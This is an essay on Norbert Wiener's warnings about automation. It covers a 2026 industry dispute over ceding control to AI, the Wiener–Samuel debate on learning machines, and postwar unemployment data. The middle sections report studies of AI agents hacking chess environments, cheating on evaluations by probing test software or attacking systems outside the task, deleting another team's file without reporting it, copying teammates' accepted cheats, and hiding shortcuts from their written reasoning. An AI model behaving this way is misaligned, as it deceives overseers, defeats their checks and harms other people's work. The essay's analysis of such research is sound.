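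Wiener knew that his refusal would do almost nothing to keep the research from the missile builders. The government owned the paper, and he told the researcher to ask there. The company could get it with enough effort, so he could "only protest *pro forma*". The paper was probably his long report on prediction, which anyone could buy as a book from 1949.

James Fenwick, writing in the American Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Fenwick (1947) argued in *Pure Science* that, since nobody can tell which discoveries will turn out to be useful in war, Wiener's reasoning seemed to require scientists to suppress all of them. He also thought it was unfair to blame the military, because scientists had brought nuclear fission to its attention. Above all, he argued that research had become collective and depended on large sums of government money,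 so one person's withdrawal could be only a "brave but utopian gesture". During the war, Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than 200 million dollars in research contracts.

The argument about money is the strongest of these, because managers of a project with many qualified staff can replace one person who refuses. The objection about suppressing everything is weaker. A scientist can withhold a paper from someone who is openly building missiles without withholding everything that might one day help to build one. Fenwick's alternative was socialism, which he believed would remove the causes of modern war, but it was even less practical as a reply to a letter from an aircraft company.

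In the same year, Wiener himself ruled out suppressing the new techniques as a general policy. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that they "belong to the age" and that suppression would only hand them to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. He thought the best he and his colleagues could do was to help a large public understand where the work was leading, and to confine their own efforts to fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology.

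The letter makes more sense as part of that plan. Wiener wrote that he was glad the paper was hard to get, because this let him raise a serious moral issue. He sent the letter to other scientists so they could decide for themselves, and publishing it in a national magazine brought the issue to far more people than a private refusal would have. It is much harder to show that the letter changed what any of the scientists did.

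In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Together the employees changed their own company's conduct, which is more than Wiener achieved alone, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies disagreed in November 2026 about what to hand over to machines. Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They reasoned that if AI proves better than people at work such as curing diseases and preventing disasters, keeping it from taking control would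 make no sense and might even be wrong. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The evidence about opinion inside the company came from unnamed sources. The article called the view common, but elsewhere described it more narrowly as a consensus among "some employees". It also quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which anyone can check. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values.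 But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions do not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

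Amodei's main defence was that the report had confused governing a society with completing a task. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling the handover of governance to AI "a terrible idea". His view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish was "mixed". He thought this was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses, and to limit how independently AI systems build their successors.

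Wiener's idea of know-what gives this distinction some support. Almost everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so accident statistics can show whether a machine drives better than a person. No similar statistic can show that a machine has written a better national budget, because people disagree about what a budget is for. The comparison with self-driving cars is therefore a weak argument for giving AI authority over public decisions.

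The line between governing and completing a task is harder to draw in practice. Dubarle's machine would hold no office, and its work of collecting information, forecasting likely events and working out the best decision would consist of tasks. But if officials always followed its advice because it had more information than they did, it would in effect be governing, even though people kept every formal power. Distributing a society's resources is also closer to governing than to driving a car. An autonomous weapon's single task could be to decide who dies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, so it is unclear where he would put these cases.

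Amodei's rivals sounded firmer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Axios's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted Amodei accusing unnamed competitors of repeating such slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would be doing something different in its products if it applied such limits to its own models.

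Both sides mostly discussed whether people or machines should be in control, but Wiener would also have asked which people. A promise to keep humans in charge would still allow a few executives or officials to use AI to control everyone else, which was the danger he saw in the governing machine. Amodei's appeal to democracy at least answers the question of which people should be in control. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objected that nobody had voted for the companies' project of building machines to replace people. Voters seldom approve a technology in advance, but legislatures can restrict one, and Lovely's objection is strongest if the companies move too fast for legislatures to do so.

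Wiener's assurance that the machine is too crude to act independently no longer holds. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that many people in the industry expect AI to end up running companies and governments. He said they agree that this is inevitable but not that it is good. Ball rejected this "silent consensus" and thought its supporters had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. But he admitted he could be wrong if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

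A company run by AI agents would also lack some of the protection that human organisations have, because it would have few employees who could refuse to do something, as Wiener did. An army of autonomous weapons would likewise have few soldiers who could disobey an unlawful order. Automating tasks can therefore make it easier for a few people to control the rest, even if no machine ever governs. Engineers could build refusals into the machines, but whoever controls the machines might be able to remove them.

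## The 1960 dispute over learning machines, tested on AI systems

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines that learn can escape the full control of the people who build them. *Science* published the article in May and, in September, a refutation by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program was Wiener's best example. Tests of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 mostly support Wiener's view of what learning machines may do. They also give Samuel some support, because the systems' behaviour depends heavily on how their developers trained them.

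### What Wiener claimed

Wiener wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, which had led many people to conclude that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

He used games to explain how. The simplest game-playing machine gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces won or freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. Opponents find it rigid, and a trick that beats it once will beat it again. A learning machine periodically reviews past games, works out which weights best fit the wins, and plays on with those weights, so the old trick may fail. Since nobody chose the new weights, the machine can surprise its designer.

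Wiener thought good commanders learned from records in the same way. Admiral Nelson took bold risks because he knew from earlier battles how inexperienced the continental fleets were. If he had assumed the enemy would always find the best reply, he would have fought long, indecisive battles and perhaps lost.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he warned that a fast machine may finish its task before they understand it. An off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

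Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000. After 180 days the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles, but an owner who counts the stock every week will catch the problem at 280,000. The example shows that control depends on how often somebody checks compared with how quickly the damage builds up, even when the machine is not especially fast.

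Wiener also warned that a machine may reach its stated goal at the cost of what people wanted. He thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch missiles. They would have to learn from war games, because too few people would survive a real nuclear war to collect its lessons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

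Suppose the rules give 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and take away 5 for each city the machine's own country loses. A cautious plan that destroys 3 bases and loses no cities scores 30. A reckless plan that destroys 12 bases and loses 15 cities scores 120 − 75 = 45, so the machine chooses it, even if those are all the cities the country has. Learning makes the problem worse, because a machine that tries more plans is more likely to find the reckless one.

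Wiener connected this danger with old stories about magic, including the Monkey's Paw and the djinnee. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

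Finally, he argued that people want machines to be both intelligent and subservient, as slaveholders wanted slaves to be. A slave has to be intelligent to be useful and subservient to be safe, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who was the slave of a less intelligent Roman and ended up running his master's affairs.

### The program that beat its author

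Samuel had described his program in his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter in checkers (draughts). He didn't tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether it helped or hurt. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could play better than he could.

In one of its methods, the program scored a position as it stood, then scored it again by looking several moves ahead and evaluating the positions it could reach. If the second score was higher, the first had been too low, and the program had probably given too little weight to the features in its favour.

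Suppose freedom to move and control of the centre each have a weight of 1. The program leads by 2 on the first and trails by 1 on the second, so it scores the position at 2 − 1 = 1. Looking ahead gives a score of 4. The program might then raise the first weight to 1.5 and lower the second to 0.5, which brings the score to 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, closer to 4. As the program adjusts the weights over many positions, its scores come to predict how games develop.

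Samuel held constant the large weight for being ahead in pieces. This gave the learning a direction, since otherwise the program could have made its two judgements agree by giving every feature a weight of zero. In the terms Wiener had used for chess machines, Samuel made that part of the goal a constraint and left the rest open to learning.

The program is good evidence for Wiener's first claim. Samuel wrote every instruction and still lost to it, because he could not have written down the winning weights himself. But the program also shows how much the builder can control. It could play only legal moves, could use only features Samuel had thought of, and could not stop counting pieces when it evaluated a position. Wiener noticed that such programs played clumsily near the end of a game, when few pieces are left, because they used one strategy throughout.

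Beating Samuel was also a modest achievement, because a program can beat its author without playing very well. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone in AI research but says it "never lived up to the billing that it received". Its fame left the false impression that computers had solved checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

### Samuel's refutation

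Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage. A machine has no will, he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that a machine cannot act until somebody has told it how to proceed. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

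Samuel's claim that nothing new comes out of a machine could mean two things. The first is that everything a machine does has causes in what people supplied. This is true of his checkers program, whose winning weights came from his rules, his features and the games it played. The second is that people know what will come out because they know what they put in. The program refutes this, since Samuel would probably not have lost to it if he could have foreseen its moves. Wiener's warning requires only that the second meaning be false.

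Samuel's argument about will also doesn't address Wiener's main example, the war machine that wins on points. That machine has no will of its own, and is dangerous because it does exactly what its rules reward. Samuel's argument applies better to Wiener's comparison with slaves, which suggests that a machine might have wishes opposed to its owner's. Even there, Wiener could have accepted Samuel's second alternative, because he had argued since 1943 that a fully mechanical system can have purposes.

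Samuel made one exception, for large nets of nerve-like parts that some researchers hoped to connect more or less at random and train by reward and punishment. He granted that nobody could predict exactly how such a net would behave, which made it potentially dangerous. But he noted that the largest nets then possible were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. Today's leading AI systems are enormous trained nets, so by his own account his reassurance does not cover them, although engineers plan their layout and leave only the strengths of the connections to training.

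Samuel held to this view for the machines he knew. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 he drafted comments on a paper from about 1952 in which Wiener had said that machines threatened people only as an embodiment of human stupidity. He praised the paper as level-headed and thought its conclusion still held, but he accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981). That was a fair verdict on the previous twenty years, but most computers then followed instructions that people had written out in full, so those years were a poor test of what learning machines would do.

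### What *God and Golem, Inc.* added

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener stood by his earlier claims and defined learning more exactly. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some principle. It learns, he wrote, if it adjusts that principle to improve its performance by some criterion of merit, such as winning at checkers. The criterion need not be a good one, so a machine that gets steadily better at the wrong thing is still learning. Wiener added that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to.

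Wiener also asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he made. If God is all-powerful, the contest is a sham, so Wiener concluded that it makes sense only if the creator has limits. The inventor of a game-playing machine does have limits, and Samuel's defeats show that such an inventor can lose to his machine. This answers the 1960 refutation fairly well, since Samuel had supplied everything in the program and still lost.

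Wiener was more cautious about the program itself, which he said "learns, or at least appears to learn". He also put much of the blame on people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that computers could definitely get the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel complained in 1981 that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings", but he and Wiener were not so far apart on this point, since giving a machine a careless goal and not checking on it is also a human failing.

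### Cheating in staged tests

Researchers now call the problem with the war game *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task's stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results, so a system that gets a reward by cheating may learn to cheat again. Researchers check how often this happens by giving AI agents tasks that can be finished by cheating and then reading the records of what the agents did.

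*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes one of these tests, in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won honestly but hacked its environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Both models behaved like the cheating chess machine that Wiener imagined in 1950, which treats the rules as a preference.

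Samuel would have trouble with this result, because nobody had told o3 how to hack a chess game and, as Ward points out, nothing malfunctioned. But the experimenters gave the models a goal they could not reach fairly, so the rates do not measure how models behave when they can succeed honestly.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, five models had to find hidden strings of text inside simulated computer systems, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Over 475 runs each, the models' rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). Some models searched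 the internet for published answers, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task or probed the testing software for leaks. The institute did not infer a humanlike intention to deceive. It thought cheating depended largely on how developers train a model and not just on how capable the model is.

If Samuel was right that a machine needs instructions before it can act, instructions should also be able to stop it. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* at the security company Dreadnode. He gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first set gave no warning about cheating, and the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The second set told them to solve the task legitimately and not to search online for the solution. The third and harshest set listed forbidden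 actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

Across the conditions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. That is a large effect for a few sentences of instructions, and it gives Samuel's side some support. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the harshest instructions, and the warnings made four models cheat more. Models that stopped searching the web also shifted towards probing the computers that ran the test. Wiener had warned that a constraint must block an action, but these instructions only discouraged some actions. A test with no internet connection would have ruled out web searches, though not the probing.

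### How much the developer matters

The widest comparison comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point. These are some of the results:

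| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. As in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the agent carried out the order, but anyone giving it would have assumed that other people's work was off limits.

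The small differences in the table mean little. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may not differ from the models just above and below it. But the gap between about one run in 125 and five runs in eight is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

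Samuel could cite the gap in his favor. These models are all learning machines in Wiener's sense, but some cheat nearly eighty times as often as others, so being a learning machine does not by itself explain the cheating. What people put in evidently matters a great deal. But that does not mean they knew what would come out, since Google's developers presumably did not want a model that cheats in most of its runs.

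So far, the results also count against Wiener's claim that intelligence and obedience conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and one of the strongest available models had the lowest cheating rate. But in the chess test, the later model hacked more than the earlier one. A more capable model may also be better at noticing a test and behaving well because of it, and a low cheating rate cannot rule this out. Wiener wrote about *complete* intelligence and *complete* subservience, and no current model has either.

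The order could also change when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, who could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told some agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With an empty record, 33 per cent of these agents cheated in the first round, while 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat did so. When Vaid later gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not.

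Because Vaid controlled what each agent saw, the experiments show that seeing an example of cheating causes more cheating, though they don't measure how often agents at work will see one. Samuel's account fits these agents badly. He traced a machine's apparent intentions to its programmer, but in these experiments one agent picked up a method from another, and the experimenter had only let them read each other's work.

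### Finding out in time

Wiener's claim about speed depends on whether people learn of a problem soon enough to act. In the staged tests they usually learned of it afterwards, from the records. One of the British tests went better. A mistake in the set-up made the task impossible to complete, and the model kept trying until it wrote code to contact services outside the institute. This set off an alarm, which gave the institute's staff the signal that Wiener's ataxia patient lacks, and no harm resulted.

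Such signals are not always reliable. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how training can make this worse. During one training run, engineers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced open discussion of shortcuts by more than half, a larger drop than in the shortcuts themselves, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled.

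This supports two of Wiener's claims. The developers wanted honest work, but the training rewarded not mentioning dishonest work, so the penalty was what Wiener called a "colourful imitation" of their purpose. It also damaged the feedback that people need to correct a model. The same kind of thing would happen if a doctor punished patients for reporting pain. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not normally penalise what models write in their reasoning, so in this case people noticed the problem and learned from it.

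Stopping a cheat may also come too late if other agents have already seen it. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. A reviewer who rejects every cheat an hour after it appears could still lose control of the group. Hiding rejected work from other agents might do more good than labelling it.

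### Whether good behaviour carries over

Samuel's view would be much stronger if developers could train good behaviour into a system once and rely on it everywhere. There is some evidence that they can. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then put the model itself into fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from behaving well in a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, also helped.

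The same experiments show how easily developers can fool themselves. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but it did no better on separate audits because it had learned only to handle the test. Developers who looked only at the score would have thought they had succeeded when, like the machine in Wiener's war game, they had only won on points.

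Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the earlier result, which came from particular kinds of training and older models. But it does mean that what is put into a machine will not necessarily come out in a new situation.

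Bad behaviour can carry over as well. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In Samuel's checkers program, a bad lesson about the centre of the board could affect only how it played checkers. Samuel was used to machines with one narrow job, where a programmer could list everything the machine might do.

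### Reports from ordinary use

All of these rates come from situations that researchers designed, often to make cheating easy or tempting. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* instead collects 3,607 incidents from ordinary use, which people reported on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss faults. Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI model sorted them into overlapping categories.

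By far the largest specific category is "overeagerness", at 43 per cent. Destructive actions make up 17 per cent and reward hacking only 6 per cent. The model rated 79 per cent of the incidents as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 per cent as severe. The staged tests may therefore have drawn attention to the wrong failure. These users complained far more often that an agent had done too much, like the broom that went on fetching water, than that it had faked a result. Few complained of fakes, perhaps because a good one is hard to notice.

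The collection cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counts the tasks that went well and people rarely post about them. It does show that agents also misbehave outside laboratories. Staged tests can also have real victims, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) says OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to learn how a test was scored.

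## Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment and the labour statistics

Wiener expected automatic machines to put people out of work long before any machine acted against its owner's wishes. In "The First and the Second Industrial Revolution", the ninth chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted unemployment so severe that the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke". Nothing like this happened in the period he named. Machines did eliminate many particular jobs, and economists now disagree about whether AI has begun to eliminate office jobs.

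### The forecast

In Wiener's account, the first industrial revolution replaced muscle, and the second would replace "all labor performing judgments of a low level". His main example was a car assembly line run by a computer. Photocells and gauges would send the computer data on the state of the work, motors would act on its output, and more gauges would measure the results. The same computer could also do the accounts and most of the routine paperwork, so office workers would be no safer than those on the assembly line.

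He did not think cost would prevent this. The largest computers of the time cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that paid for designing each one from scratch. He estimated that a smaller standard model, good enough to run a factory, would cost a few thousand.

Wiener estimated that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, while admitting that he was no expert on the economics. He thought a war with a major power such as Russia would cut this to less than five years, because the army would take the workers and the government would pay for machines to replace them, as it had paid for radar. He had already made both estimates in the first edition, according to a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* story of August 1950 reposted on the blog Afflictor. Counted from 1950, the main forecast gives a date between 1960 and 1970. Nobody can check the shorter estimate,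 because the war never happened.

Wiener thought some trades, such as the corner grocery and the corner garage, were safe because they were too small to pay for the machinery or too varied to program. He thought farm labourers were partly protected because they cover a lot of ground and deal with changing crops and weather. In *Cybernetics*, he had written that skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution.

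### The slave-labour argument

Wiener argued that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever one thinks about its feelings. Its owner pays to buy and maintain it but pays it no wage, and anyone who competes with it has to accept the same terms. If a machine does a worker's whole job for $500 a year, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that. Nobody can live on that amount, so the worker loses the job. Wiener pointed out in *Cybernetics* that this had already happened to men who dug with shovels, because no wage they could live on was low enough to compete with a steam shovel.

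In *Cybernetics*, Wiener called "competition" the key word in his warning about machines and labour. He allowed that people might benefit if machines took over unpleasant work, but he thought it could not be good to judge machines only by the money they save. He proposed a society based on values other than buying and selling. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he added that industrialists would install whatever promised a quick profit, and that they could get out before the crash reached them.

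Wiener's argument, which compares machines with slaves, is sound for one worker and one job. It supports a forecast of mass unemployment only if displaced workers cannot find other work. Slaves could compete with free labourers for almost every job because they could do nearly all the same work. The machines of 1950 could do only a few things, which left people many other jobs. The comparison would become more accurate if machines could do most kinds of work.

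### A lost article and a letter to Detroit

In 1949 the *New York Times* invited Wiener to describe the coming machine age. The Sunday editor asked for a rewrite, and the paper then asked for the first draft again so that it could combine the two. By then Wiener was in Mexico, and he gave up on the article. The second draft stayed in the MIT archives until a researcher, Anders Fernstedt, found it in December 2012. The blog Beyond THC reproduces long excerpts, together with the *Times* reporter John Markoff's account of what happened.

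In *The Machine Age*, Wiener (1949) warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories went on valuing people as they did. He was more careful about economics in this article than in the book, and wrote that nobody could say when a machine would be worth using instead of a person until there was more experience. His rule for what machines could do was roughly that if people can do something "in a clear and intelligible way", a machine can do it too. The rule does not cover the many things that people do easily but cannot explain.

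In August of the same year, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers. A leading corporation had asked him whether it should start making servomechanisms, and he had refused to advise it. In the letter, available as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he wrote that he would have recommended a cheap, small, fast computer with sensors and motors, which would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". He expected a critical situation in ten to twenty years, or large-scale industrial unemployment within two if there was a war.

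Wiener told Reuther that the union could either take part in making the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or try to suppress the idea. He promised to support either policy without payment. If the union did nothing, he would have to look for an honest company with liberal labour policies, but he admitted that he knew of none strong enough to keep control of the results.

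He had made an earlier attempt before 1948, when he talked to one or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of industrial unions, who were sympathetic but could not take the matter further. He thought union officials knew all about wages and shop disputes but had no training in the larger questions. Reuther replied with interest, and the two men later met, but the union never went into the business of building automatic factories.

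By 1954 Wiener no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as he had in 1950. He had attended two large meetings with business managers and was delighted that many of the managers saw the social dangers. TIME's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honour at a management society's dinner in Manhattan, which may have been one of these meetings. Still, he kept the prediction about the depression in the book, and the only new evidence he offered was the good will of people at conferences.

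### What happened between 1950 and 1975

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1933 to date*. The last column is the number of people in work divided by the population aged 16 and over.

| Year | Unemployment rate | People in work | Share of population in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.3% | 58.9 million | 56.1% |
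| 1953 | 2.9% | 61.2 million | 57.1% |
| 1958 | 6.8% | 63.0 million | 55.4% |
| 1961 | 6.7% | 65.7 million | 55.4% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 77.9 million | 58.0% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 85.8 million | 56.1% |

Unemployment never rose above 6.7 per cent between 1960 and 1970. Even in 1975, after a sharp rise in oil prices and a deep recession, it was far below the 14.3 per cent of 1937, the lowest official rate from 1933 to 1940. Those older figures count people in government relief jobs as unemployed. In 1976 the economist Michael Darby counted them as employed instead, which lowered the 1937 rate to about 9 per cent, still higher than in 1975.

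The share of people in work was the same in 1975 as in 1950 because two large changes cancelled out. The share fell by about ten percentage points for men, who were staying in education longer and retiring earlier, and rose by about ten for women. Some of the men who stopped looking for work may have lost their jobs to machines, and the unemployment rate would not include them.

Manufacturing employment rose from about 15 million in 1950 to 18 million in 1975, although its share of jobs outside farming fell from about a third to less than a quarter. Farming, which Wiener had thought partly protected, lost more than half its workers, mostly because of tractors, harvesters and chemicals, which replaced muscle more than judgement. Many corner groceries also closed, because they lost customers to supermarkets rather than to automatic shops.

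### The cybernation alarm

In the early 1960s it was still reasonable to think Wiener had been right. Manufacturing lost nearly two million full-time-equivalent jobs between 1953 and 1958, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time equivalent employees*. Employment then partly recovered, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment in Manufacturing in the United States* puts factory employment in 1960 about 10 per cent above its 1950 level but still below its 1953 peak. Each time the economy recovered from a recession, unemployment settled at a higher level than before.

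In *Cybernation* (1962), the social scientist Donald Michael coined the title word from Wiener's "cybernetics" to cover both automation and computers. He expected that within two decades machines would do "a credible job of original thinking", at about the level of a middle manager. He also saw that employers would often redesign the work instead of having machines copy the worker. Electronics firms, for example, had automated mainly by printing circuits, which removed the need to wire them.

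In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent a stronger warning to President Lyndon Johnson. It argued that machines could now produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Since most people get their income from jobs, they would not be able to buy what the machines made. The committee therefore proposed that everyone should have a right to an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

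Some of the committee's evidence was good. The official count of 4 million unemployed left out people who had stopped looking for work, and the committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs. Unemployment among black teenagers was about 30 per cent. But the committee also suggested that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, when in fact they added more than nine million nonfarm jobs in the next five.

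### The commission's answer

In *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Johnson (1964) had already asked Congress for a commission on automation, and Congress set one up in August. According to The New York Review of Books, its job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson took no part in any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them.

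*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, attributed the high unemployment to weak demand for goods and services. The Commission calculated that if output per hour rises by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force grows by 1.9 per cent, total output has to grow by about 4.7 per cent a year to keep everyone employed. Shorter working hours reduce this to a little over 4 per cent. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose. When growth increased to more than 4.5 per cent a year from 1960 to 1965, unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent.

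The fall in unemployment after the 1964 tax cuts is good evidence for this view. Machines were no less capable than before, yet employers hired more people as soon as customers had more to spend. The Vietnam War complicates this evidence because it raised military spending and took young men out of the labour market. But military orders are also a form of demand, so the war does not support the theory that machines had made workers unnecessary.

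The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but that the people who lose those jobs can suffer badly. Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years. Many of the black farm workers replaced by machines moved to cities just as factories were cutting the jobs they could have done. Unemployment averaged about 3.9 million in 1964, but 14.1 million people were unemployed at some point in the year. The commission recommended public jobs for people who could find no others, and a minimum income for families. Reuther and four other members signed the report but added that it lacked "the tone of urgency" its subject required.

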